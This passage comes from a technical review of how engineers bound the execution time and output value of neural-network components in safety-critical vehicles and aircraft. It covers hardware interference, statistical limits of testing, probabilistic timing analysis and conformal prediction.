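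Other cores can affect even a core's private cache. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, modelled the four-core Raspberry Pi 4 to find its "interference channels". The aviation guidance AMC 20-193 uses this term for hardware resources through which an application may behave differently from how it behaves alone. Each core has a small private cache, but everything in it must also be in the large shared cache. When one core displaces an item from the shared cache, the item can disappear from another core's private cache too. The researchers argue that analysing only the hardware, the program or the operating system is not sufficient. Their method combines all three analyses, and includes preventing programs that interfere badly with each other from running at the same time.

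Becker and colleagues report that researchers had come to consider sound analysis of modern processors almost impossible. They recommend choosing processors that are easy to analyse, such as the simple 8-bit chips they used in their experiments.

This advice is hard to follow for large neural networks, which usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of arithmetic operations in parallel. *RTGPU* (2025) lists several reasons why GPU running times vary, including data transfers that the system cannot interrupt and competition between programs that share the chip. The ordinary processor that usually sends the GPU its work adds further variation. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA removed that processor from the repeating loop, so that camera frames go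 straight to the GPU, which starts its own work. In a camera-to-display test, the difference between the longest and shortest software processing times for a frame fell from 1.70 to 0.01 milliseconds.

This is a large improvement in measured timing, but measurements do not establish an upper bound on execution time. When Sinha and colleagues increased the number of independent loops on one GPU from one to five, the longest times still rose. They attribute this to effects inside the GPU, such as competition for its memory, which need better hardware controls.

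*Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) derives a safe limit on the total time for a GPU task whose parts depend on one another. Its scheduling and analysis reduced the worst-case time by up to 33 percent compared with existing methods.

### Timing a neural network

A neural network is in one respect ideal for timing analysis. Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker note in *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (2024) that its control flow is fixed, with no branches that depend on the input. The radar routine has 2,047 paths, but a typical image classifier has only one, and the sizes of its layers determine how many times each loop runs.

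The running time is almost constant only if the processor is also predictable. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports ten runs of a network on an NVIDIA GPU, using code without conditional branches or loops of varying length. The first layer took between 323 and 327 microseconds, but the whole network took between 16 and 54 milliseconds. The variation could only have come from the hardware.

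Kirschner and colleagues designed a processor to avoid this problem. Its 16 cores work from their own local memories, and a further core moves data in and out on a schedule that a compiler calculates in advance from the WCET of each piece of the network. Only one transfer takes place at a time, so the cores cannot interfere with one another. *MultiVic* (2025) describes a processor of this kind in which external memory is the only remaining source of variation in timing. The schedule allows each access to it the worst-case time.

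Other teams keep to conventional processors. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that turns a trained network into plain C code, which engineers can examine with an ordinary static timing tool. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an image-recognition network based on GoogLeNet. Adding the time bounds for each layer gave a total of 29 billion cycles, of which two layers accounted for 24 billion. Spreading the work over four cores lowered the bound by only 8 percent, because those two layers still ran sequentially.

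Their figures also show the limits of the method. The timing tool had no model of the intended chip, so they calculated the bounds for a different one. They added a margin for interference between cores instead of analysing it. When they ran the code on the intended chip, the cores interfered heavily with each other while loading the input.

Smaller networks can already meet real deadlines. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a controller for a model racing car that must produce an output every 100 milliseconds. On Patmos, a processor built for timing analysis, the controller is guaranteed to finish within 82.83 milliseconds. The guarantee depends on fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has a set number of decimal places. With floating-point numbers, the running time is too hard to predict to guarantee that the deadline is met. *Towards On-Board Implementation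 of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) limits each run of its network to 1 millisecond and includes a check of the WCET against the software's time budget.

### What would replace each ingredient?

An engineer who has bounded the running time of such a network would need to replace almost every part of the timing analysis to bound the network's output value.

A timing tool doesn't need to know what a program is for, because every cycle counts toward execution time whether or not the output is correct, but a tool that bounds value needs a specification of correct output. This might be fairly simple for the helicopter's weight, where the estimate must lie within a set number of kilograms of the true weight, but nobody knows how to write one for a pedestrian detector.

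The control-flow graph does not help analysts bound the value of an image classifier's output. In conventional code, the branches show how the program treats different situations, so an analyst can examine them one by one. An image classifier has no such branches, and a clear view differs from a wet windscreen only in the numbers that pass through the network. This is why a network's execution time can be easy to bound even when the value of its output is hard to bound. Analysts can follow ranges of numbers through the layers, much as abstract interpretation follows sets of cache states, but a range of pixel brightness does not describe weather or pedestrians.

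Value is also harder to bound piece by piece than execution time is. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues could bound the first large layer at 8.16 billion cycles without considering the others. But only the network's final answer has a value, because each earlier layer outputs a grid of intermediate numbers that are neither right nor wrong.

Even between whole components, values may not combine the way times do. A second stage can usually still finish after a slow first stage, but it cannot recover a cyclist that the first stage missed.

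Adding up times is not always straightforward either, as the anomaly on the ColdFire processor shows. Hardware designers can address this by building chips, such as *MultiVic*, on which the times of separate parts combine safely. Perhaps system designers could likewise arrange components so that their values add up. On the vehicle's points scale, this would require the components to make mistakes independently, but fog or glare can mislead several sensors at once, and designers have less control over those conditions than over the design of a chip.

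Missing knowledge also weakens value bounds more than time bounds. The engineer who didn't know about the limit on strong echoes got a time bound of 96 instead of 68, which might still be good enough. But suppose a classifier's answer has value 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If there is even one permitted picture on which the analyst cannot rule out a mistake, the worst-case value bound is 0, however well the classifier handles the others. The contrast is weaker for numerical outputs. An analysis of the weight estimator might guarantee an error of at most 80 kilograms when the true maximum is 50, and this could still be useful.

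The search for the worst case also becomes much larger. For the radar routine, the solver had to choose only four whole numbers, but a value analysis has to consider every permitted picture. The number of possible small grey pictures, with 100 by 100 pixels and 256 brightness levels, is over 24,000 digits long. Nearly all of these pictures look like random noise that no camera would ever capture. To exclude them, the analyst needs a description of the pictures that a camera could take in the operating domain.

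At this point, a timing tool has a model of the processor. That model may be incomplete or wrong, but it describes a finite object whose manufacturer has the design. Bounding value requires a model of the world in front of the camera, including road users, weather, lighting and dirt on the lens. It also requires facts in place of loop bounds, such as how much of a cyclist a parked van may hide. An engineer can confirm the limit of three strong echoes by reading the code, but confirming a fact about cyclists and vans requires a study of the roads.

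### When running time depends on right answers

The problems of bounding time and bounding value sometimes overlap. In *Utilising Assumptions to Determine the WCET of Multi-component Classification Systems*, Burns and Baruah (2024) analyse a chain of classifiers whose total running time depends on what is in the image and on whether the classifiers are right. They accept that a comprehensive model of the environment is often "impossible (or infeasible) to derive", and use explicit assumptions instead.

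One example is a system that identifies the breed of every cat and dog in an image. An initial step takes 1 unit of time per animal, and a sorter then takes 5 units to decide whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Dogs go to a breed classifier that takes 12 units, and cats go to one that takes 10. The total is therefore 18 units for a dog and 16 for a cat.

Suppose the image contains at most two cats and two dogs. Once the system has found both dogs, any remaining animal must be a cat, so the system can skip the sorter and save 5 units. The same four animals then take different times in different orders:

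| Order | Time for each animal | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, dog, cat, cat | 18, 18, 11, 11 | 58 |
| Cat, dog, cat, dog | 16, 18, 16, 13 | 63 |

No order takes longer than 63, so this is the WCET. For larger numbers of animals, Burns and Baruah find the worst order by dynamic programming, the technique that Agrawal and colleagues used for their tables. Let F(c, d) be the longest time that the system may still need after it has classified c cats and d dogs. While either animal could come next,

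F(c, d) = the larger of 16 + F(c+1, d) and 18 + F(c, d+1)

When only one kind of animal is possible, its lower cost applies, and when the assumptions allow no more animals, F is zero.

Small changes to the assumptions can noticeably change the bound. In one example, an image has at most eight animals, with at most five cats and at most six dogs, and an image with more than three dogs has at most one cat. The WCET is 129, but it drops to 119 if the last rule also applies to images with exactly three dogs. Burns and Baruah treat such assumptions as axioms, so the analysis provides no guarantee if the real environment violates them.

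Burns and Baruah then allow the sorter to make mistakes. If it sends a cat to the dog-breed classifier, that classifier returns "unclassified" and the system tries the cat-breed classifier. The cat still gets the right label, but labeling it takes 28 time units instead of 16. To calculate a WCET, they need a limit on how many mistakes the sorter can make in one image.

With at most ten animals, and at most eight of either kind, the WCET is 200 units if the sorter makes at most two mistakes and 210 if it makes at most three. Without the sorter, the system would run the two breed classifiers in turn, which takes at most 206 units in the better order. The sorter therefore lowers the WCET if it makes at most two mistakes, but raises it if it may make three.

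The limit of two mistakes per image is a worst-case value bound on a learned component, and no timing tool can supply it. An engineer who distrusts the limit can assume that the sorter is wrong about all ten animals. The WCET then rises to 280 but remains finite, and a fast enough processor could still meet the deadline.

That pessimistic figure ensures only that the system meets its deadline. The analysis assumes that the breed classifiers recognise animals of the wrong kind and return "unclassified". If the dog-breed classifier instead labels a misdirected cat as a poodle, the system finishes with that cat after 18 units, ten fewer than it would have needed to find the right answer.

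## How much can testing establish about the worst case?

Burns and Baruah had to assume that their sorter makes at most two mistakes per image. One way to check such a limit is to test the component and count its mistakes. In black-box testing, testers give a system realistic inputs and check its outputs without examining how it works inside. They can rarely try every input, so they have to generalise from a sample.

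### What a test without failures supports

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of p failures per hour, and that one failure does not make another more or less likely. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−pn). A bad system can therefore pass a test by luck. To limit that risk, testers find the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

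e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 3 per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were higher, a test of that length would produce a failure at least 95 percent of the time. This does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is within that limit.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the same figure from an annex to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics and software. For 99 percent confidence, the figure rises to 4.6 billion hours. If the system fails once during the test and nobody changes it, 95 percent confidence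 takes about 4.7 billion hours.

The same rule works for single answers. On the vehicle's points scale, the testing needed looks like this:

| Points | Wrong at most once in | "Clear" answers needed, all correct | Time at ten per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 minutes |
| 6 | 1 million | 3 million | 3.5 days |
| 9 | 1 billion | 3 billion | 9.5 years |

These times are too optimistic. Two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so five minutes on an empty road is much closer to one test than to 3,000. Somebody also has to know the right answer for every picture. Still, testing looks feasible for three or four points on a single component, but not for nine points on a whole system.

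### The case against testing for very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 used this arithmetic to make a general argument about safety-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. On average, testers would wait 1.14 million years for one copy of such a system to fail, or 114 years for the first failure if they ran 10,000 copies at once. To distinguish it reliably from a system ten times worse, they would need to see three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

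Running the tests faster than real time helps only some systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer already handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate saves no time. Checking whether an answer is right also often takes longer than computing it, which limits how fast the tests can run.

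Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could find and fix faults until the trend predicted a low enough failure rate. They extrapolated the trends from six experimental programs. In one, the failure probability per input dropped from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as developers removed the first six faults. On these trends, finding just the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

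Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The faults that remain rarely cause failures, so fixing each of them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. The only way to test a fix is to run the system for another long period without failures.

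They also calculated what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after a clean test. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a one-in-ten chance of running another 9,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours must first see a billion failure-free hours, or have had strong reasons to trust the program before the test began.

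Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing systems so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable, rather than giving up on testing. Draft British nuclear guidance from 1991, for example, never credited safety-critical software with better than one failure in 10,000 demands, a claim that about 30,000 test demands without a failure would support. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), they stressed that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt had moved to whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers could be trusted.

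### Is failure random at all?

Software does not wear out, and a program given the same input in the same state will either always fail or never fail. Butler and Finelli still treat failures as random because the inputs a program receives from its environment are unpredictable.

Daniels and Tudor reject this for most software. They imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. They also argue that running a million copies for an hour each is no substitute for running one copy for a million hours.

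The example is consistent with the 3/n rule. A clean run of 35,040 hours supports a claim of at most one failure per 11,700 hours, and one failure in four years is below that rate. But the rate does not show that every copy of the program will fail on the same day, 29 February, which a safety engineer would want to know. A worst-case value bound has to hold on every day, including that one.

### Driving to safety

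*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

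Real cars will sometimes be involved in deaths, and developers usually want to show that their cars are better than human drivers. If the true death rate were 20 percent below the human one, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. The task is much easier for less severe outcomes because they are more common:

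| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers (clean test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| 20 percent better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, the supplier Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo based such estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little here, because the 275 million miles come from the same calculation as the 3/n rule, which doesn't use the normal distribution, and the 11-billion-mile test would include about 100 deaths, enough for the normal approximation to work well.

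### Starting from what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock calculated their clean-test figure without using anything engineers knew about the car before road testing. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use that knowledge without overstating it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied it to the same death rate in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2020).

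Suppose design reviews and simulations have made the engineers 90 percent confident that their car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would also need the probability they assign to every other possible death rate, and few engineers could justify those numbers. The conservative method considers every set of probabilities consistent with their 90 percent confidence and uses whichever gives the least favourable result. Here, the least favourable assumption is that the car has a 90 percent chance of being exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and a 10 percent chance of being very slightly worse than them, because testing would expose a much worse car more easily.

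The odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. If h is the human death rate per mile and g is the goal, n miles without a death multiply the odds by e^((h−g)n). The distance needed is

n = ln(19/9) / (h − g) ≈ 69 million miles

This distance is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. But if the engineers start with only 10 percent confidence that the system meets the goal (odds of 1 to 9), the required distance rises to 476 million miles.

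The answer depends on the 90 percent confidence, which is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development method by its record. After n successes in n projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n+1)/(n+2). To reach 90 percent, a manufacturer would need eight earlier designs that all met the goal. Showing by driving alone that even one of them was 100 times safer than human drivers would take over 27 billion miles without a death.

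Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on a simple, conventionally verified safety system that can stop the car when the learned components go wrong. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars. Under their suggestion, most of the confidence would come from the part of the car that is not learned.

Once failures occur, the method can also require many more miles than the classical one. In an example with 43 deaths, it required 79 billion miles, while the classical calculation required 5 billion. If the stated 90 percent is the only information the method starts with, no amount of failure-free driving can justify a claim that the car is better than the original goal.

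Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the method's conservatism is relative, because the most pessimistic starting belief for one claim may not be the most pessimistic for another. The calculation also assumes that each mile is an independent trial, which is clearly untrue of miles driven by the same car through the same storm. They cite results showing that small departures from independence can change the answer significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may influence one another.

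The method is practical for modest targets. Zhao and colleagues consider robots that inspect offshore rigs, where one failure per 1,000 miles might be acceptable. If engineers are 90 percent confident before testing that a robot meets a goal ten times stricter, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough, compared with about 3,000 under the 3/n rule.

### Why learned components are harder to test

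Everything so far also applies to conventional software, but its testers can look inside the program and measure coverage, such as the share of its branches that the tests have run. They can then write new tests for the branches they missed. A typical image classifier has no branches, so one picture runs all of its code. Testers therefore learn almost nothing from complete code coverage about how many of the possible pictures the classifier handles correctly.

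Testers could instead try to cover the operating domain, but they would have to decide which differences between pictures matter. The National Academies describe a classifier meant to distinguish bears from dogs, which relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. A test set with hundreds of bears in snow and dogs on grass would not have exposed this unless the testers had also thought to include a dog in snow.

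To generalise from tested pictures to untested ones, testers also have to assume that the component behaves smoothly, so that a picture "between" two familiar ones gets an answer between theirs. Small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture can break this assumption. According to the National Academies, the best networks answered correctly only about 70 percent of the time on a well-established benchmark of such attacks.

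Daniels and Tudor say that after any software change, testers must start again unless they can justify keeping the earlier results. For conventional code, testers may be able to show that a change affects only one routine. Retraining can alter every number in a network, so that argument is rarely available. Yet the National Academies consider regular retraining a requirement for systems in open surroundings, where new kinds of vehicles and other objects keep appearing. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would drive about 1.8 million miles a month. If the developer retrained the network monthly, no version would complete the 3.9 million failure-free miles needed for even the weakest claim about injuries.

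### An average is not a minimum

The most serious limitation of testing is that a failure rate is an average over the conditions in the test, and a longer test would not change this. Suppose a component's "clear" is wrong once in 100,000 times in good visibility and once in 100 times in fog, and that fog accounts for one check in a thousand. The average error rate is about 2 in 100,000, or 4.7 points on the vehicle's scale. In fog alone, the component scores only 2. If the operating domain includes fog, the component's worst-case value bound can be no higher than 2, and a designer who entered 4.7 in the scheduling tables would have a system that is unsafe in fog.

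The average is also sensitive to distribution shift. If the vehicle moves to a coast where fog accounts for one check in five, the error rate rises a hundredfold, to about 2 in 1,000, even though the component has not changed.

Real detectors show the same pattern. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a widely used type of object detector on road scenes and tested how many of the people in new pictures it found. It found 65 percent of the 24,650 people across all conditions, 65 percent of those in clear daylight, and 5 of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. A sample of 22 is too small for a precise estimate, but the true share in those conditions is very probably below half. The detector also missed the only truck in a foggy night scene, but one truck is too few to estimate a useful rate.

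Herd and colleagues propose keeping a separate estimate, with its own uncertainty, for each combination of conditions. Engineers can then see where to test more or where to forbid operation, but the total amount of testing becomes much larger. To show that the detector misses at most one person in 1,000 in fog at dawn or dusk, testers would need about 3,000 such people, and the detector would have to find all of them. At the rate such people occurred in this data, that would require a dataset of more than 3 million people, unless the testers deliberately looked for fog. Each category also contains its own hard cases, such as fog with a low sun, so however finely the conditions are divided, each estimate is still an average rather than a minimum.

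Testing is better suited to the typical value in Agrawal and colleagues' model. Suppose testers run a component 3,000 times on a random sample of real use and record the smallest value. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95 percent confident that at most one execution in 1,000 will fall below it. Conformal prediction and extreme value theory build on this kind of reasoning. However, the test does not limit how far below the recorded minimum an execution may fall, and the safety argument depends on that limit.

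### What test miles can show

Testing works well for events that happen often. According to Kalra and Paddock, Google's self-driving cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015 and were involved in 11 crashes, two of which involved injuries. A comparison they cite found that the cars might have fewer property-damage-only crashes than human drivers do, but the cars had driven too few miles to support conclusions about injuries or deaths.

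Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the car, are more common still. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 of them from 51 months of Waymo's road tests. They fitted several models of how software improves as developers fix its faults, and checked each model's past predictions against what happened next. By their best estimate, the car had an even chance of driving another 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. Such estimates help a company plan its tests, but they cover disengagements rather than crashes, and Zhao and colleagues warn against treating a falling disengagement rate as proof that the car is getting safer. If the latest software update has made the car worse, the models also cannot detect this until the next disengagement.

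Even a long and excellent record would measure only average performance. A fleet might drive the 161 million miles needed to show that it is involved in 20 percent fewer injuries than human drivers. Someone deciding whether to replace human drivers across a city should care mostly about that figure. But people repairing a closed motorway need to know what the cars do when they reach the cones, and millions of miles of ordinary driving provide little evidence about that. If every car runs the same software, they may all make the same mistake there, just as every copy of the leap-day program fails on the same date.

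## Can a bound that holds with a stated probability be enough?

A worst-case value bound must hold in every permitted execution, which testing cannot establish. Testing can support a weaker claim, for example that the value falls below a stated number in at most one execution in a million. Timing engineers began making claims of this kind around 2000, when processors were becoming too complex for static analysis. In *What Really is pWCET?* (2023), Bozhko, Marković and colleagues credit Edgar and Burns with one of the pioneering papers. Burns later co-wrote the 2020 paper on value bounds.

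### Run times with a probability attached

A program's probabilistic worst-case execution time (pWCET) is a curve that gives, for any time budget, an upper limit on the probability that a randomly chosen run takes longer. *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019) describes a program with four paths that take 10, 20, 30 and 40 units of time. The slowest path handles a fault that occurs in at most 1 percent of runs. The program therefore never exceeds a budget of 40, and it exceeds a budget of 30 in at most 1 percent of runs. A designer who can tolerate that overrun rate may be able to use a slower processor.

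The probabilities of interest usually lie between one in 10,000 and one in a million billion. Most of these are far too small to measure, so engineers extrapolate from the longest times they have recorded. They usually use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that researchers have also used to predict floods from records of heavy rain. It shows that, under certain conditions, the tail of a distribution has one of a small family of shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

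In one version of the method, the engineer picks a high threshold, keeps only the runs that exceed it, and fits this formula to the amounts by which they do so:

P(excess > t) = (1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is negative, there is a longest possible time. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−t/σ), and long times quickly become rare. If ξ is positive, they become rare much more slowly.

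Suppose 1 percent of runs take longer than 40 milliseconds, and σ is 1 millisecond. The time that one run in a billion exceeds then depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Time exceeded once in a billion runs |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 48 ms |
| 0 | 56 ms |
| 0.1 | 80 ms |

In practice, a fit often cannot distinguish between these shapes. For example, *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan, 2024) estimates a shape of 0.0, with a standard error of 0.1, from 4,419 response times of a mock social network server.

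### Conditions and critics

The original theory requires the runs to be independent and to come from the same distribution. Later versions allow some dependence, provided the pattern does not change over time. Engineers can check these conditions with statistical tests, but they also need measurements that represent future use. Measurements can pass every test and still describe only the conditions in which they were taken. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean call getting representative measurements a key open problem.

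Choosing the threshold is also difficult. If it is too low, ordinary runs distort the fit, and if it is too high, few runs remain. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, point out that there is no definitive rule for choosing it. They start instead from an inequality that holds for any distribution. In its simplest form, the inequality means that if a program takes 10 milliseconds on average, at most one run in ten can take 100 milliseconds or longer.

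Such limits can be very loose. For a function in the driving software Autoware that estimates the vehicle's acceleration, an earlier inequality method gave a limit of about twice the longest time observed, meant to be exceeded at most once in a thousand runs. Toba and colleagues tighten the limit by reducing the influence of extreme measurements. But engineers still have to estimate the averages in the inequality from data, so the limit can still be too low if some kind of slow run never occurred in the data.

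Recent applications have had mixed results. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026) reports and rejects tail models for an industrial program that aligns sensor scans, based on 1,000 runs per session. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) obtained more regular fits for a system that estimates people's posture from radar, using 10,000 frames per setting. The shape parameters were between −0.12 and −0.08, which suggests that the times have an upper limit. The one-in-a-million times were only 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds above those from a simple rule that adds 5 percent to the 99.9th percentile. The paper still presents the system's record of meeting deadlines as an empirical result rather than a proof.

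### From running time to output quality

Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan applied extreme value theory to "convergence times", such as how long a learning algorithm takes to train. For logistic regression, a simple classification method, they predicted that the longest of 1,000 training runs would take 11.4 seconds, with a 95 percent range of 10.9 to 11.8. The longest run took 26.8 seconds. Across four training methods, the true maximum fell within the predicted range in 57 percent of cases.

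They had more success with three neural networks that controlled simulated machines. One brought a ball to rest on a tilting beam, another kept a pendulum upright, and the third steadied an oscillating mass. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations of each and predicted the longest time the machine would take to settle. They count nine of their 12 ranges as containing the true maximum, though the figures they list give only eight. Since these were 95 percent ranges, 11 or 12 should have contained it. Every miss was unsafe, because the true maximum was above the predicted range. For example, the ball took up to 19.3 seconds to settle in 5,000 runs, but the range ended at 18.8.

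Settling time depends on how well the network steers, so this experiment comes close to bounding value. It also satisfies the theory's conditions unusually well, because the researchers drew every starting position at random from a fixed range. Road driving satisfies them less well, because a vehicle meets long runs of similar scenes and the mix of scenes changes with the season and the route.

When a classifier's answers are simply right or wrong, its errors don't vary in size, so there is no tail to extrapolate. Numerical outputs are more suitable, such as those of the helicopter weight estimator. Its errors do have a tail, and a distribution fitted to that tail might predict errors somewhat larger than any in the tests. But this assumes that the largest errors arise in the same way as the moderately large ones. If ice on a sensor causes a completely different kind of error, a record of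 ordinary errors won't predict it.

Timing engineers can sometimes change the hardware to make their measurements representative. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean mention a test mode in which an arithmetic operation always takes its longest possible time, whatever its inputs. Engineers testing an image classifier cannot similarly make every picture of a road as hard to classify as the hardest one.

### What the smallest test value guarantees

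Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, needs no assumptions about the tail. It requires only that the test cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent cases from the same source satisfy this.

Suppose engineers test a component on n cases and note the smallest value. The next value can be lower only if it is the single smallest of all n + 1 values. At most one of the n + 1 can be that, and each has the same chance, so

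P(next value < smallest of the n) ≤ 1/(n + 1)

This gives an exact meaning to the typical value in the 2020 model, which Agrawal and colleagues suggest measuring as the smallest value observed. If engineers take the smallest value from 999 suitable tests, the probability that the next execution falls below it is at most one in 1,000.

To bound the probability of a violation at one in a million, they need 999,999 tests. For a vehicle that checks its path ten times a second, even this bound allows an average of 0.036 violations an hour, or about one every 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such vehicles could average 36 violations an hour.

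The guarantee is also an average over all the test sets that the engineers might have drawn. For the one they did draw, there can be a 37 percent chance that the true violation rate is above one in a million. To be 95 percent confident that it is not, they need about 3 million tests, the same number as under the 3/n rule for failure-free testing.

If a classifier scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single wrong answer in the tests makes its smallest value zero. Engineers can then use a higher value as the bound and accept more violations, because the next value falls below the k-th smallest of n test values with probability at most k/(n + 1). They can also use this probability limit to set a safety margin. Suppose a network estimates the distance to obstacles, and its fifth-largest overestimate in 99 tests was 2.5 metres. If the vehicle subtracts 2.5 metres from every estimate,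 the obstacle will be closer than the corrected estimate with probability at most 5 percent. This works for any network, but an inaccurate one will need a large margin.

Conformal risk control extends the method from the probability of a violation to the average size of a loss. Suppose the loss is the share of pedestrians in a picture that a detector misses, and the designer wants an average of at most 1 percent. The designer tests the detector on 999 pictures and makes it more cautious until the losses add up to at most 9. Adding 1, the largest possible loss on the next picture, keeps the total within 10, which is 1 percent of 1,000. This controls only the average, so the detector may still miss everyone in one picture out of a hundred.

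### The safety argument with probabilistic bounds

A designer could replace the worst-case value bounds in the two-stage example with such bounds. Suppose the bounds for P2, Q1 and Q2 each fail with a probability of at most one in a million. If the system measures its value correctly, it can miss its target only when at least one of the three bounds fails. The probability of this is at most three in a million, even if the components tend to fail together.

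However, the system runs Q1 only after P2 has yielded less than usual, perhaps because of fog. If this happens once in 1,000 executions, all of Q1's violations might fall within those executions. Q1 could then fail once in every 1,000 times the system relies on it.

### Bounds from the training data

Learning theory tries to do without separate test cases. A generalisation bound limits the gap between a network's error rate on its training pictures and its average error rate on new pictures from the same source. With n independent training pictures and H different networks that the training could have produced, a simple version puts the gap, with 95 percent confidence, at no more than

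√((ln H + ln 20) / 2n)

A network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln H is about 22 million. With a million training pictures, the formula gives a maximum gap of 333 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. If engineers instead test one finished network on a million new pictures, H is 1 and the gap is at most 0.12 percentage points.

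The bound is loose because it has to cover every network training might have produced, including networks that memorise their training pictures and fail on all others. Large networks can memorise even randomly assigned labels, so knowing a network's size isn't enough to rule out memorisation. More refined bounds account for how far training moved the network from its starting point, or how much it can be compressed. Some of these bounds are below 100 percent, but usually still well above the error rates measured in tests.

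The simple formula gives a smaller gap for small networks, about 5 points for one with a thousand 8-bit parameters. The European aviation regulator, EASA, asks developers for generalisation bounds, but even a tight one would limit only an average error rate.

### Guarantees for particular situations

Like a failure rate, a conformal guarantee is an average and can be much weaker in fog. Suppose, as before, that one check in 1,000 is in fog, so 999,999 tests include about 1,000 foggy ones. Suppose also that all the lowest values occur in fog. A new foggy case then has about a one-in-1,000 chance of falling below the smallest test value. Averaged over all weather, the chance is still the guaranteed one in a million, but a vehicle would have an average of 36 violations in an hour of fog.

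On the foggy coast, where fog accounts for one check in five, the overall probability rises to about one in 5,000. Engineers can correct for this distribution shift by giving foggy test cases more weight if they know how much more common fog has become. They cannot do this for a condition that never occurred in the tests. Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the bound after each violation to keep the long-run rate close to its target. This requires the right answer to be available soon after each decision, and the method can react only after violations have begun.

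A more direct solution is to calculate a separate bound for fog. A one-in-a-million guarantee in fog requires 999,999 foggy cases, which means collecting about a billion cases of ordinary driving. This method can't provide a separate guarantee for each exact picture without further assumptions, because almost every picture is new.

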